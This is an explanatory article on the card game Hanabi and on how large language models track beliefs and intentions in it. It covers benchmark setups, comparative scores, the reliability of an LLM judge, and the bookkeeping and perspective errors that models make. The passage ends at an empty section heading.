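# How language models handle beliefs and intentions in the card game Hanabi

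## Hanabi and what its players must infer

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The French designer Antoine Bauza published it in 2010, and in 2013 it won the Spiel des Jahres, an award for the best board game of the year. The players build coloured stacks together and may talk about the cards only through a small number of restricted hints, so they must work out much of what they know about their own hands from what a partner meant. Researchers first used the game to test programs that learn by playing it. More recently, they have tested how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, keep track of what others know, work out why a partner gave a hint, and give hints that a partner will understand.

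### The rules

The deck has 50 cards in red, yellow, green, blue and white. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. In Bauza's (2016) rulebook, the players are absent-minded firework makers who have mixed up the powders, fuses and rockets for a big display. They must put them in order by building one stack per colour, rising from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards in a game of two or three, or four cards in a game of four or five, with the cards facing the other players.

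The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player uses one token, names a colour or a rank, and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. At least one card must match. Discarding returns a token and is allowed only when the team has fewer than eight. A played card must be the next one in its colour's stack. If it isn't, the play is a misplay, so the card goes to the discard pile and the team loses a life. After a play or a discard, the player draws a new card. Completing a stack with its 5 also returns a token.

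The game ends when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life. Otherwise, once someone draws the last card, every player takes one final turn. The score is the sum of the highest cards in the stacks, so a team that has reached 4, 3, 5, 2 and 1 scores 15 out of a possible 25. A team that loses its third life with 14 points scores 0 in *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), which follows the published rules, but 14 in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), which lets the team keep its points.

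Bard and colleagues calculate that a two-player team can give at most 29 hints in a game. The team wants to play 25 of the 50 cards. When the deck runs out, the players still hold ten cards and can play at most two of them, so at least eight of the 25 unwanted cards are never discarded for a hint. That leaves at most 17 discards that earn hints. The team also starts with eight hint tokens and can earn four more by completing stacks (completing the fifth ends the game). This is too few hints to tell the players both the colour and the rank of every card they need to play. Discarding to earn hints also risks losing points. If the team discards both green 2s, the green stack can never pass 1, and the team loses four points.

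### What a hint says and what it implies

In an example game between Anna and Ben, the yellow stack stands at 1 and the other stacks are empty. Ben holds, from left to right, a yellow 1, a red 1, a blue 4, a green 3 and a white 4. He has received no hints. Anna says "red" and points to his second card.

The literal content of this hint is what Ben can infer from the rules alone. His second card is red, and the other four are not, because Anna had to point out every red card. If we ignore what Ben can see elsewhere, each of his cards could have been any of 25 combinations of colour and rank before the hint. Now the second card has five possibilities, red 1 to red 5, and each of the others has 20. Only the red 1 would fit. If Ben sees no other red cards, the chance that he holds it is three in ten, because three of the ten red cards are 1s, so playing the card on the literal content alone would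 be a poor bet.

But Anna used a token to give this hint, and Ben can ask why. She would hardly use a token now on a red card that he cannot play for a long time. If she had wanted to stop him from discarding a valuable card, such as the only red 5, "5" would have been the clearer hint. The most likely explanation is that the card is the red 1 and that she wants him to play it. Ben can also infer something about his other cards. If the red 1 were his only 1, Anna could have said "1", and he would have played the card with little hesitation. Her naming the colour instead suggests that he holds another 1 that cannot be played. He does hold one, the yellow 1, and playing it would lose a life. The example follows one by Bard and colleagues, who point out that a player can make both inferences without having agreed anything with the partner beforehand.

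A hint's implied content is what a player can infer from a partner's choice of that hint over the alternatives. It is less certain than the literal content because it holds only if Anna reasons as Ben supposes. Players may also draw inferences from plays and discards, which everyone sees, and from the absence of a hint they expected. Groups that play together often settle on conventions, shared rules that give a hint, play or discard a meaning beyond its literal content.

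Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measure this extra information by comparing how often plays fail with the exact probability of failure, given the hints the player has received and the cards in view. Players who use conventions succeed more often than this probability predicts. They also compared humans with a series of trained agents, the first of which uses no conventions by construction, while later ones use progressively more. On the conventions that both humans and agents use, humans did no better than the second of five levels. Humans had the advantage in hints that point to a card other than the ones they touch, which no agent in the series learned to use. One such hint is the finesse, in which a hint about a card that is not yet playable lets another player infer that they hold the missing card.

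### Four tasks for a player

Tracking knowledge is the most mechanical part. Ben must remember what each hint established and ruled out, and combine hints from different turns. Ramesh and colleagues describe a player who holds a green 2 without knowing it. One partner points out the player's 2s and another points out the green cards, so the card that both hints touched must be the green 2. Anna has to track the same information about Ben's hand, or she will use tokens to tell him things he already knows. This tracking produces a belief state for each card, which consists of the identities its holder still considers possible, with their probabilities if the player uses them.

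Ben must then infer the purpose of the hint, which he cannot do by bookkeeping alone. Anna, in turn, must choose a hint that he will interpret correctly. Even a simple program can take this into account. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes one called Intentional, which Eger and colleagues wrote in 2017 and which later played with humans. For each of the partner's cards, the program decides whether the partner should play, discard or keep it. It then scores each possible hint by how many of the touched cards the hint would move towards the intended action, and rejects any hint that it predicts will cause an unintended play or discard. Anna's alternative hint, "1", would fail such a test if Ben tends to play any 1s she shows him.

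Finally, Ben has to choose a move, and a correct belief about his own cards does not always determine the best one. He may be sure that he holds a red 1 but also see that Anna is about to discard the last copy of a card the team needs. He then has to decide whether to play the red 1 or use his turn to warn her. If he is only fairly sure of his card, the decision also depends on how many lives the team has left.

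### Theory of mind, first and second order

Much of this depends on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and intentions to others and use them to predict their actions and choose one's own. First-order theory of mind concerns what a partner knows or intends. Anna uses it when she notes that Ben does not know he holds a red 1, and Ben uses it when he concludes that Anna wants him to play the card. Second-order theory of mind concerns what a partner thinks I know or will understand. Anna needs it to predict what Ben will think she means by "red".

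*LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same hint to test both first-order and second-order theory of mind. The player who gives the hint writes down the reason for it and a prediction of how the partner will interpret it, and the partner writes down an interpretation. The first-order test is whether the interpretation matches the reason, and the second-order test is whether the prediction matches the interpretation. *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2019) counts from zero instead, calling a player's belief about their own cards level 0, an estimate of the partner's belief level 1, and "I believe you believe I believe" level 2. Only levels 1 and 2 involve another mind, and they correspond to first and second order.

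Even first-order beliefs are hard to estimate in Hanabi, because Ben can see Anna's cards and she cannot. Suppose she holds two red 1s and hints that one of his cards is red. Ben sees her red 1s, so for him only eight red cards are unaccounted for, and only one of them is a 1. Taking the hint literally, he would put the chance that his card is a 1 at one in eight, but Anna might assume he puts it at three in ten. To estimate his belief properly, she would have to consider the hands she might be holding.

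### Why Hanabi became a research challenge

Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a test for artificial intelligence because it lacks the guarantee that made chess, Go and two-player poker tractable. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can compute an equilibrium strategy, one from which neither side gains by departing, and be sure of a certain minimum result against any opponent. In Hanabi, how good a strategy is depends on what the partners do, and a team can get stuck in a poor equilibrium. When nobody gives informative hints, players have no reason to pay attention to hints, and so no reason to start giving informative ones. Players also cannot discuss the problem separately, because every signal is a move that uses up a turn.

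Bard and colleagues argue that theory of mind is the way to handle Hanabi's difficulties, and they base this on how people play. Even in their first game, beginners point out playable cards because they reason that their partner cannot see them, and they confidently play cards they can only partly identify. When experienced players write down their conventions, they justify them by what one player will think another intended. Bard and colleagues admit that the role of theory of mind here is hard to quantify. They set two challenges, self-play, in which one learning process controls every seat, and ad hoc play with unknown partners. They expected reasoning about others to matter in ad hoc play as well.

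The case is weaker for self-play, and their own paper contains a counterexample. In a family of hand-written programs, the player giving a hint uses a fixed procedure to choose a recommended move for each partner, numbers the recommendations, adds them up, and encodes the sum in the choice of hint. Each partner sees every hand but their own, so they can work out the others' recommendations and subtract them from the sum to find their own. A closely related program that encodes information about the cards comes close to the full 25 points with five players. These programs don't need to infer each other's intentions because they share the code. Identical players can therefore score highly with very little theory of mind, but a partner who has never seen the code won't understand the hints.

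### Language models and false-belief stories

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. Its training text may include the rules of Hanabi and discussions of strategy, but the model need not have been trained to play. A reasoning model is a language model also trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In the comparison by Ramesh and colleagues, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as reasoning models and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 do not. The two DeepSeek models have the same number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, so size alone does not determine whether a model counts as a reasoning model.

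Most tests of theory of mind in language models have used short stories. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) describes the classic one, which Wimmer and Perner told to children in the early 1980s. Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, and she moves it to a green one while he is out. Wimmer and Perner asked the children where Maxi would look for the chocolate when he came back. To answer correctly, a child must distinguish where the chocolate is from where Maxi believes it is. None of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

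Large language models often pass false-belief tests. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites one set of experiments in which GPT-4 performed at human level. It also describes how Ullman (2023) altered well-known stories to remove the false belief. In one original, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and is misled about what is inside. GPT-3.5 passed many of the originals and failed the altered versions. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) similarly summarizes the wider literature as showing that models have some sensitivity to what characters believe, but less than humans do, and that this sensitivity breaks down under small changes to the story.

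Kouwenhoven and colleagues found one reason when they gave 17 models 192 versions of such stories. In half of them, the character sees the object move and so has a true belief. Wording the question with "thinks" ("X thinks the book is in the ...") improved the answers when the belief was false and worsened them when it was true. People tend to write "she thinks" when they know she is wrong, and the models seem to have learned that association. The researchers do not conclude that the models lack theory of mind, only that such a learned pattern can help or hinder it. Newly written stories remove part of the difficulty, because models cannot have seen them in training. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) generate new stories by program and still find most models worse at questions about minds than at questions about the state of the world.

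In all these tests, the model reads a complete story about other people and answers a question, and nothing further happens. In Hanabi, the model is one of the players and lacks information itself. Every hint, play and draw changes what somebody knows, so an error on turn 10 can still distort a decision on turn 30. A wrong guess about a partner can lose the team a token, a life or a card it cannot replace. Ramesh and colleagues prefer the game to static psychological tasks for these reasons.

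The added realism makes a model's score harder to interpret. A model may score badly because it misread its partner, lost track of a card, or knows little about strategy. Because guides to Hanabi conventions have been published, a model that interprets a hint correctly may be recalling a rule from its training data. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from the final score alone, so Liang and colleagues also collect what the models write about each hint.

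## How language models are set up to play, and how they score

A language model only reads and writes text, so it needs a separate program to run the game. Ramesh and colleagues use the Hanabi Learning Environment, which Google DeepMind released in 2019. The engine shuffles and deals the cards, counts tokens and lives, and determines which moves the rules allow.

### One turn

At the start of a turn, the researchers' code converts what the current player can see from game engine data into text. One prompt that Ramesh and colleagues gave to o4-mini comes from the last turn of a two-player game. The team has three lives and one hint token, and the deck is empty. The red stack is at 2, yellow at 4, green at 2, white at 3 and blue at 1. The prompt lists the discard pile, the partner's five cards, and what each player has learned from hints. It describes the model's own cards using only the information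 from hints. The third is a 3 of unknown colour, the fourth is a blue 2, and the other three are unknown.

A numbered list of legal moves follows. Moves 0 to 4 discard a card, moves 5 to 9 play one, and the rest give hints. The blue 2 fits on the blue 1, so move 8, which plays the fourth card, is certain to score a point. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with the number of its chosen move. The engine applies the move and, if the game isn't over, the code writes a new prompt for the next player. With the list, the model doesn't have to work out which moves are legal, but it can still misplay, because playing a card that doesn't fit is also legal.

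Models don't always answer in a usable form. GPT-4o occasionally named an unavailable move, and models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families sometimes didn't follow the required format, which could stop a game. Ramesh and colleagues advise other researchers to write code that keeps asking for a valid answer and, if none comes, rebuilds the game from its recorded moves and continues.

A separate copy of the same model plays each seat, so these games are self-play. The copies cannot communicate privately. Nothing carries over from one turn to the next unless the researchers include it in the new prompt, so the prompt determines what information about earlier hints is available to the model.

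### Watson, Sherlock and Mycroft

Ramesh and colleagues compare three prompt settings, which differ mainly in how much of this record-keeping they leave to the model.

| What the prompt contains | Watson | Sherlock | Mycroft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | No | Yes | Yes |
| Own cards | Colours and ranks from hints | The same, plus all remaining possibilities | Colours and ranks from hints |
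| What partners know about their cards | Colours and ranks from hints | The same, plus all remaining possibilities | Nothing; the model must work it out |
| Moves since the player's last turn | No | No | Yes |
| Strategy advice | Three short priorities | Detailed | Detailed |
| The model's notes from its last turn | No | No | Yes |

Watson is meant as a lower bound and as a test of a model's existing knowledge of Hanabi. Its instructions tell the model to aim for a high score and to consider safe plays first, then useful hints, then safe discards. In the example game from the previous section, Anna has just said "red" and pointed to Ben's second card. A Watson prompt for Ben would describe that card as red with an unknown rank and his other four cards as unknown. It would omit that those four are not red, even though this is part of the hint's literal content. The prompt does include what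 each partner has learned from hints, because the models repeated hints when the researchers left this out. Once the deck is empty, the prompt also names the player who will take the last turn, so that nobody gives a hint to someone who can no longer use it.

Sherlock tests how well the models can play with substantial help. The engine supplies a belief state for every card in every hand, listing the colours and ranks that earlier hints have left open. Ben's second card would appear as red with ranks 1 to 5, and each of the others as yellow, green, blue or white with ranks 1 to 5. These lists contain no probabilities, and the engine bases them on hints alone. If Ben could see both red 2s elsewhere, his second card's list would still include the red 2. The prompt therefore states how many copies of each card exist and tells the model to subtract the ones it can see and calculate the probabilities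 itself. It also advises the model to look for playable cards, for hints that would let a teammate play, and for discards that do not lose a critical card. The model has to rate every legal move from -1 to 1.

Neither the Watson nor the Sherlock setting includes a list of earlier moves. Ben would read that his second card is red, but not that Anna had just told him so. A human player would use this timing to work out what the hint implies. A model in either setting has to guess its partner's purpose from the current state of the game.

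Mycroft is closer to how people play. The prompt lists each move since the player's last turn, so Ben would read that Anna had just given him a red hint. But the engine no longer supplies the remaining possibilities for his cards or what his partners know. The model has to work these out and write them down for every player. On its next turn it gets this record back, along with the previous game state, its ratings of the moves, its choice and its reasons. Under the instructions for updating the record, after a hint the model must remove the named colour or rank from the possibilities for each card the hint did not touch. After a play or discard, it must shift the remaining cards along and enter the new card as unknown.

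Each model gets back only its notes from the latest turn, so any fact it fails to copy is lost from its record, and an error can persist. Each player also keeps a separate record, so two players may disagree about what a third knows. Ramesh and colleagues chose this design because a model's full set of earlier prompts and answers exceeded the amount of text it could process in games longer than 30 turns, and a game usually takes at least 60.

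### Overall scores

The study covers 17 models from eight developers. Eight are reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. The other nine include GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played ten games at each team size from two to five players, first with Watson and then with Sherlock, which makes 80 games per model. Every model got the same deals because the engine shuffled the deck using ten fixed random seeds. Only o3, o4-mini, Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also played with Mycroft.

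Reasoning models generally scored above 13 out of 25, even with Watson, while other models generally stayed below 10. The best averages, between about 15 and 18, came with Sherlock, which helped most reasoning models and hurt most of the others. Grok-3-mini averaged 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four, and o3 scored half a point higher than it with two. Each average comes from only ten games, so a half-point difference is too small to rank the two models. The gap between reasoning models and the rest is much larger, and it remains when Ramesh and colleagues leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

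The number of parameters does not explain this gap. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, was among the weaker models, while Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model with 235 billion, was among the stronger ones. Llama 4 Maverick often played cards it knew little about and quickly lost all its lives. Its games and those of Mistral Medium 3 lasted only 20 to 25 turns on average, compared with more than 60 for most models in the Watson setting. Longer games did not always mean higher scores, since GPT-4.1 took slightly more turns than the best reasoning models but scored fewer points.

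### The effect of team size

The best reasoning models tend to score lower in larger teams, though DeepSeek-R1 with Watson and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Sherlock are slight exceptions. With Watson, o3 scored highest in teams of two to four, but in teams of five it scored 0.9 points lower than DeepSeek-R1.

The game itself may be part of the reason. Five players hold 20 cards after the deal, which leaves 30 in the deck. They can therefore make at most 35 plays and discards, 30 while there are still cards to draw and five in the final round. A perfect game needs 25 plays, which leaves at most ten discards to earn hint tokens. With the eight initial tokens and four from completed stacks, five players can give at most 22 hints, compared with 29 for two players. Each player also has to follow four other hands instead of one.

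The pattern changes with Mycroft, where three of the four models did worse with two players than with three or four. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this mainly to mistakes in the models' own records, which they say do more harm in a two-player game.

They also argue that language models may cope better with different team sizes than agents trained for Hanabi, whose scores fall from above 20 with two players to about 15 with five. But those agents' scores come from cross-play, while the language models' come from self-play. R3D2, an agent that Sudhakar and colleagues trained in 2025 to handle different team sizes, is a fairer comparison. In self-play, it scores at least 20 with two to four players and about 18 with five. Its decline is also modest and starts from a higher score than the language models', so the comparison gives little reason to think that language models cope better.

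### Specialised agents and human players

Programs trained only on Hanabi do much better in self-play. Ramesh and colleagues cite several that reach about 24 points with two players. Their developers trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a program plays repeatedly and adjusts itself towards moves that lead to higher scores. This typically takes tens of millions of games.

Agents trained on fewer games score far lower. Ramesh and colleagues trained agents with MAPPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for teams, on 64,000 games for each team size. Average scores over successive blocks of 6,400 games never exceeded 8.8 points at any team size. The best language models score about twice as much without any training aimed at Hanabi, though their training data may have included text about the game. The agents that reach 24 points in self-play score much lower with unfamiliar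 partners.

For a human baseline, Ramesh and colleagues collected the scores of 80,699 games from BoardGameGeek, a website where hobbyists log the board games they play. For each team size, they compared these scores with the best model's average with Sherlock. The best model was o3 for two and five players and Grok-3-mini for three and four. These averages are at roughly the 25th percentile of the human scores. Experienced players score about 18 to 23, and the models trail them most clearly in small teams.

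The percentile describes only the strongest of 17 models at each team size, with the engine tracking hints for them, and it is approximate. People who log their games are probably keener than the average player, which would raise the human scores. But some of them may have recorded lost games as 0, while the models kept the points they had earned in theirs, which would lower the human scores and raise the models' percentile.

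### Why the benchmarks disagree

Published scores for the same model can differ widely. DeepSeek-R1 averages 14.2 out of 25 in two-player games with Watson. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that also covers planning, competitive board games and negotiation, reports 6 out of 25, also with two players. In *LLM-Hanabi*, Liang and colleagues report 30 out of 100, which would be 7.5 out of 25 if the scale converts directly. A reader who saw only the two lower scores would conclude that DeepSeek-R1, a leading reasoning model of early 2025, could barely play Hanabi.

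Team size is unlikely to explain the lower score in *SPIN-Bench*, since both results come from two-player games. A lack of information in the prompt is also an unlikely cause. The SPIN-Bench prompt already contains the rules, the remaining possibilities for each card and much of the strategy advice that Sherlock uses. To make Sherlock, Ramesh and colleagues added the number of copies of each card, instructions to calculate probabilities and rate every move, and a notice about the final round. They also had Grok-3-mini play one five-player deal ten times with the SPIN-Bench prompt and ten times with Watson. It averaged 14.5 with the SPIN-Bench prompt and 12.2 with Watson, though DeepSeek-R1 might respond differently.

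The number of games could matter more. Ramesh and colleagues criticise SPIN-Bench for not stating how many games or which seeds it used. In their own test, one of the ten Watson games ended with only 3 points, and without it the average would have been 13.2, a full point higher. An average over two or three games could be off by much more, but over ten games a gap of eight points would require most of them to go badly.

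How a benchmark scores lost games can also change its results. Suppose a team has 17 points at the end of each of ten games but loses its third life in two of them. It averages 17 if it keeps its points in those two games, but 13.6 if they count as 0. Counting lost games as 0 could change the ranking of models, because Gemini 2.5 Pro played aggressively until it had lost two lives and sometimes lost the third before the deck ran out, while Grok-3-mini consistently avoided losing lives. Llama 4 Maverick would lose many of its few points. Differences in scoring lost games probably do not explain the disagreement over DeepSeek-R1, because Ramesh and colleagues describe keeping the points as standard practice and cite *SPIN-Bench* as an example.

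Another possible cause is how the studies handle invalid answers. DeepSeek's models, like some others, sometimes break the required format. If researchers in one study prompt the model again, while those in another end the game or substitute a move, the model will score lower in the second study even if it plays equally well. Nobody has shown that this happened with DeepSeek-R1. To find out, researchers would have to run the model with both studies' code on the same deals.

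Unlike the other setups, *LLM-Hanabi* requires the model to write about each hint as well as choose moves. The writing might help the model by making it think about its partner, or it might distract it from choosing a good move. The benchmark's game score therefore reflects somewhat different playing conditions, even when converted to a 25-point scale.

Results also become outdated as models change. Chen and colleagues included Hanabi in LLMArena, a 2024 set of games for language models, before reasoning models became common. According to Ramesh and colleagues, LLMArena therefore missed the large advantage that reasoning models have. Their own study, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, has a similar limitation because its 17 models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The best of these models averaged 15 to 18. Current models may score higher, but comparable Hanabi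 scores for later models are scarce.

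## Keeping track of what each player knows

The rules determine exactly how each hint, play and discard changes what the players know, so a short program can keep every card's belief state up to date without error. The engine does this for the models in the Sherlock setting, but in Mycroft they have to do it themselves, and all four models that Ramesh and colleagues tried there scored lower than in Sherlock. The records the models wrote show some of the reasons.

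### The update procedure

The Mycroft instructions explain the procedure with a hand of three cards: a red 2, a blue 4 and a white 2. (Real hands have four or five.) Suppose Ben holds these cards in that order, from left to right, and has had no hints. Each card could then be any of 25 combinations of colour and rank.

Anna says "2" and points to Ben's red 2 and white 2. Ben now knows the rank of both cards but not their colours, so five possibilities remain for each. He also has to rule out rank 2 for his blue 4, because Anna would have had to point to that card if it were a 2. This leaves 20 possibilities for the blue 4. This step is easy to forget because nobody pointed to the card, and the instructions mark it as mandatory.

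Ben then plays the card on the left, a red 2, which fits because the red stack is at 1. The other two cards each move one place to the left, and what he knows about each has to move with it. Ben adds a new card on the right.

| Position | After the hint "2" | After Ben plays the red 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Red 2: rank 2, any colour | Blue 4: any colour, any rank except 2 |
| Middle | Blue 4: any colour, any rank except 2 | White 2: rank 2, any colour |
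| Right | White 2: rank 2, any colour | New card: any colour, any rank |

If Ben leaves his notes where they were, he will mistake the blue 4 for a 2 and believe that the white 2 cannot be a 2. He might then play the blue 4 and lose a life.

The lists show which identities are possible but not how likely each one is. To estimate that, Ben counts the copies he can't see. The deck has ten 2s, two of each colour, and one red 2 is now on its stack. If Ben can also see a green 2 in Anna's hand, eight 2s remain unseen: two white, two yellow, two blue, one red and one green, so the chance that his remaining 2 is white is two in eight.

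A player who works out the odds for each card separately can get them wrong when it has different information about several cards, because a single copy cannot be in two places. This happens in the sample response that Ramesh and colleagues publish with the Mycroft prompt, from turn 53 of a five-player game with one card left in the deck. The model worked out that the five cards it could not see were a yellow 1, a green 3, a white 1, a blue 3 and the blue 5, which the stacks, discards and visible hands confirm. Four of the five were in its own hand. According to its notes, its first card was either the white 1 or the blue 5, its second could be anything except the yellow 1, and the other two could be any of the five. It put the chance of being the blue 5 at 50% for the first card, 25% for the second and 20% for each of the others. These add up to 115%, but the total cannot exceed 100% because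 there is only one blue 5.

If the notes are right, the five cards can be distributed in 36 equally likely ways. The second card is the blue 5 in six of them (17%) and one of the two 3s, both of which were playable, in 24 (67%). The model had estimated only a 50% chance that this card was playable. It followed its instructions, but they describe the calculation one card at a time, which led to poor estimates.

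### Why every player needs a separate record

All players hear the same hints, so they can all write down the same lists for Ben's cards. But they see different cards. Anna can see that Ben's remaining 2 is white, while Ben knows only that it is a 2. If Anna writes "white 2" in her record, she may conclude that Ben needs no more help with the card, and he may never learn its colour. She has to record what she sees separately from what Ben can infer.

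Anna also can't reproduce Ben's probabilities exactly, because he can see her cards and she can't. In a five-player game, a full record covers 20 cards, each from its holder's point of view, and several entries may change before a player's next turn.

A model tracking what each player knows can forget or misrecord something that every player could observe, such as which cards a hint touched. It can also credit a player with knowledge that only someone else has. A program can keep the record for the model, as the engine does in Sherlock, but the model can still confuse the players' points of view, even with a perfect record in its prompt.

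### How far the scores fall

Averaged over all team sizes, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower with Mycroft, where the models kept the record themselves, than with Sherlock, where the engine kept it. Grok-3-mini scored about 2.1 points lower and o3 about 1.2. The drop for o4-mini was about a quarter of its Sherlock score. With Mycroft, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini 11.3, a gap of 3.6 points, compared with about two points with Sherlock.

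The drops reflect more than tracking errors, because the two settings differ in other ways. Unlike Sherlock, Mycroft lists the moves made since the player's last turn. If this list helps the models interpret hints, the drop understates the harm from tracking errors. But a model in Mycroft also has to read its old notes and write a long new record on every turn, which might make it choose worse moves even when the record is correct.

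### How accurate the records are

Ramesh and colleagues therefore also examined the records themselves. They asked a language model to judge how well o4-mini and Grok-3-mini had each tracked five-player games on five deals. The judge received the current game state, the recent moves, the player's previous and current responses, and the correct belief states from the engine. It gave scores from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (perfect).

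| What the judge rated | o4-mini | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of what each player knows | 0.325 | 0.571 |
| Use of earlier notes and recent moves | 0.202 | 0.391 |
| Consistency and completeness across players | 0.216 | 0.409 |
| Overall | 0.252 | 0.459 |

The scores fit the game results, since o4-mini also lost more points than Grok-3-mini when each had to keep its own record. This is weak evidence that better records lead to better play, because it comes from only two models.

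The judge was o4-mini, which scored its own records lower than Grok-3-mini's, so bias toward its own work cannot explain the gap. The judge's reliability is a bigger concern. Ramesh and colleagues publish one judged record from each model beside the engine's correct version. A card-by-card comparison shows that ten of the 20 entries in the o4-mini record are correct, but the judge gave it 0.2 for correctness. In the Grok-3-mini record, 17 of the 20 are correct, and the judge gave it 0.8. The scores therefore do not measure the share of correct entries, and Grok-3-mini's average of 0.459 does not mean that more than half of its entries were wrong.

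The engine's version is also an imperfect answer key, because it ignores the cards a player can see. The researchers told the judge to look for constraints a model had invented, so the judge might penalise a model that correctly ruled out red because every red card was visible. A program that compared the entries directly and counted missing and unsupported exclusions separately would avoid some of these problems.

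### Bookkeeping errors

The o4-mini record comes from turn 15. On its previous turn, o4-mini correctly noted that three of its cards were neither yellow nor 2s, then played its fourth card, a yellow 2. Before turn 15, other players hinted white to one partner, blue to another, and red to o4-mini. The record includes all three hints, and o4-mini also ruled out the named colour for the cards that each hint did not touch.

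But o4-mini's record lost nearly all the information from earlier hints. It again lists ranks 1 to 5 as possible for all 20 cards. It no longer rules out rank 2 for o4-mini's own three cards or rank 1 for five of its partners' cards, although the prompt included o4-mini's previous notes, which contained both facts. Two more cards should have been marked as not 1s, but that information was already missing from the previous notes. The record also no longer rules out yellow for the leftmost card.

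These losses affected its reasoning about the next move. The leftmost card had 12 possible identities and the rightmost, which o4-mini had just drawn, had 20. But o4-mini described the two as "equally unknown" and discarded the leftmost. It might have made the same choice with a correct record, but it did not use the earlier hints to compare the two cards.

In all ten errors in this record, o4-mini's list of a card's possible identities is too long because the model lost negative information, which is the knowledge of what a card cannot be. The true identity always stays on the list, so these errors usually do less immediate harm than wrongly ruling it out. But the player may miss a safe play or spend a token to tell a partner something the partner already knows.

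The judge also reported that o4-mini had failed to shift a partner's cards after a discard, but the published record does not show this. In the earlier notes, all four of that partner's cards had the same full list of possibilities, so shifting them would change nothing. The new blue card is in the right position. Grok-3-mini passes both clear tests of shifting in its record, one in its own hand and one in a partner's.

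The nearest thing to a position error is in the sample response with the Mycroft prompt. At turn 53, the model noted that a partner's first card was a 4, that the next two were not, and that the last could have any rank. The partner then discarded the 4. At turn 58, the model's notes excluded rank 4 for all three remaining cards, although nobody had given that partner a hint in between. The model may have copied the exclusion from the neighbouring entry instead of moving the last card's entry along. This small slip would not by itself lead to the kind of misplay that threatens Ben in the example.

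Grok-3-mini made a different kind of bookkeeping error on turn 6. A partner had just told it that one of its cards was yellow. Grok-3-mini recorded this correctly for its own hand, but it also recorded the hint for the partner, as if the partner now knew that one of their own cards was yellow and the other three were not. This is an invented constraint, an exclusion or identification that no hint supports. It counts as a bookkeeping error because it comes from confusing the giver of a public hint with its receiver. The false entries were gone by turn 11, so an error in the notes does not always persist.

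One hint did stay missing from Grok-3-mini's notes. The three wrong entries in its turn-11 record all concern one partner, who had learned from an earlier hint which cards were 1s. The order of play and the number of tokens show that Grok-3-mini gave this hint itself on the opening turn. By turn 6, its notes no longer included the hint. Each prompt returns only the latest notes and lists only the moves since the player's last turn, so the hint appeared nowhere in the turn-11 prompt.

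Grok-3-mini then used the team's last token to tell this partner "white", so that the partner would play a white 1. Grok-3-mini's record said that the partner did not know the card's rank, so "white", taken literally, would have left five possibilities. In fact, the partner already knew that the card was a 1 and could now identify it. The hint was good even though Grok-3-mini's record did not justify it, so a good move does not prove that a model is accurately tracking what its partner knows.

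### Failures of perspective

The sample response with the Mycroft prompt also contains false exclusions that are hard to explain by lost or misplaced hints. At turn 53, the model could see all ten red cards: three in the red stack, two in the discard pile and five in its partners' hands. It correctly concluded that it held none. But its notes on what its partners knew also excluded red, even for their five red cards.

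No hint can have told these partners that their red cards were not red. The model had counted correctly, but it probably assumed that its partners could draw the same conclusion, when only it could. One partner held a red 2 and a red 3 and could not see either, so for that partner red was still possible. On its next turn, the model restored red to the lists for three of the four partners. For the fourth, its notes still listed a red 1 as a card the partner knew was not red.

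Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a smaller non-reasoning model with four billion parameters, made a more basic mistake on the first turn of a two-player game. Ramesh and colleagues publish its response, with a Sherlock prompt, to show how it played before they trained it on Hanabi games. All the stacks were empty, and its partner held a red 3, a yellow 1, a white 3, a blue 2 and a white 1. The hint "1" would have identified the yellow 1 and the white 1, which were both safe to play.

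Qwen3-4B recognised that the yellow 1 could start the yellow stack and wrote that the partner might not know this. It then considered the hints "yellow" and "1" but rejected both as redundant, reasoning that the partner holds these cards, so "they already know that from their own hand". It gave the hint "3" instead, which pointed to two cards that nobody could play for several turns.

Forgetting earlier moves cannot explain this error, because there were none. According to the prompt, the partner had received no hints about any of their cards, and each card could be any colour and rank. The prompt also included the rule that players cannot see their own cards. Qwen3-4B treated its own hand as unknown but did not consistently apply the rule to its partner. The younger children who heard the Maxi story made a similar mistake when they pointed to where the chocolate was instead of where Maxi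 believed it was.

Confused perspective is only one of the errors in the response. Qwen3-4B also claimed that no card could be played on an empty stack, when in fact any 1 can. Because of this mistake, it might have seen little use in helping its partner play even if it had correctly tracked what the partner knew. It also contradicted itself about the partner's knowledge, so it seems to have had the idea of hidden cards but applied it unreliably. One response is not enough to tell how often models confuse perspectives, and the larger reasoning models may rarely do so.

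### Repeated hints

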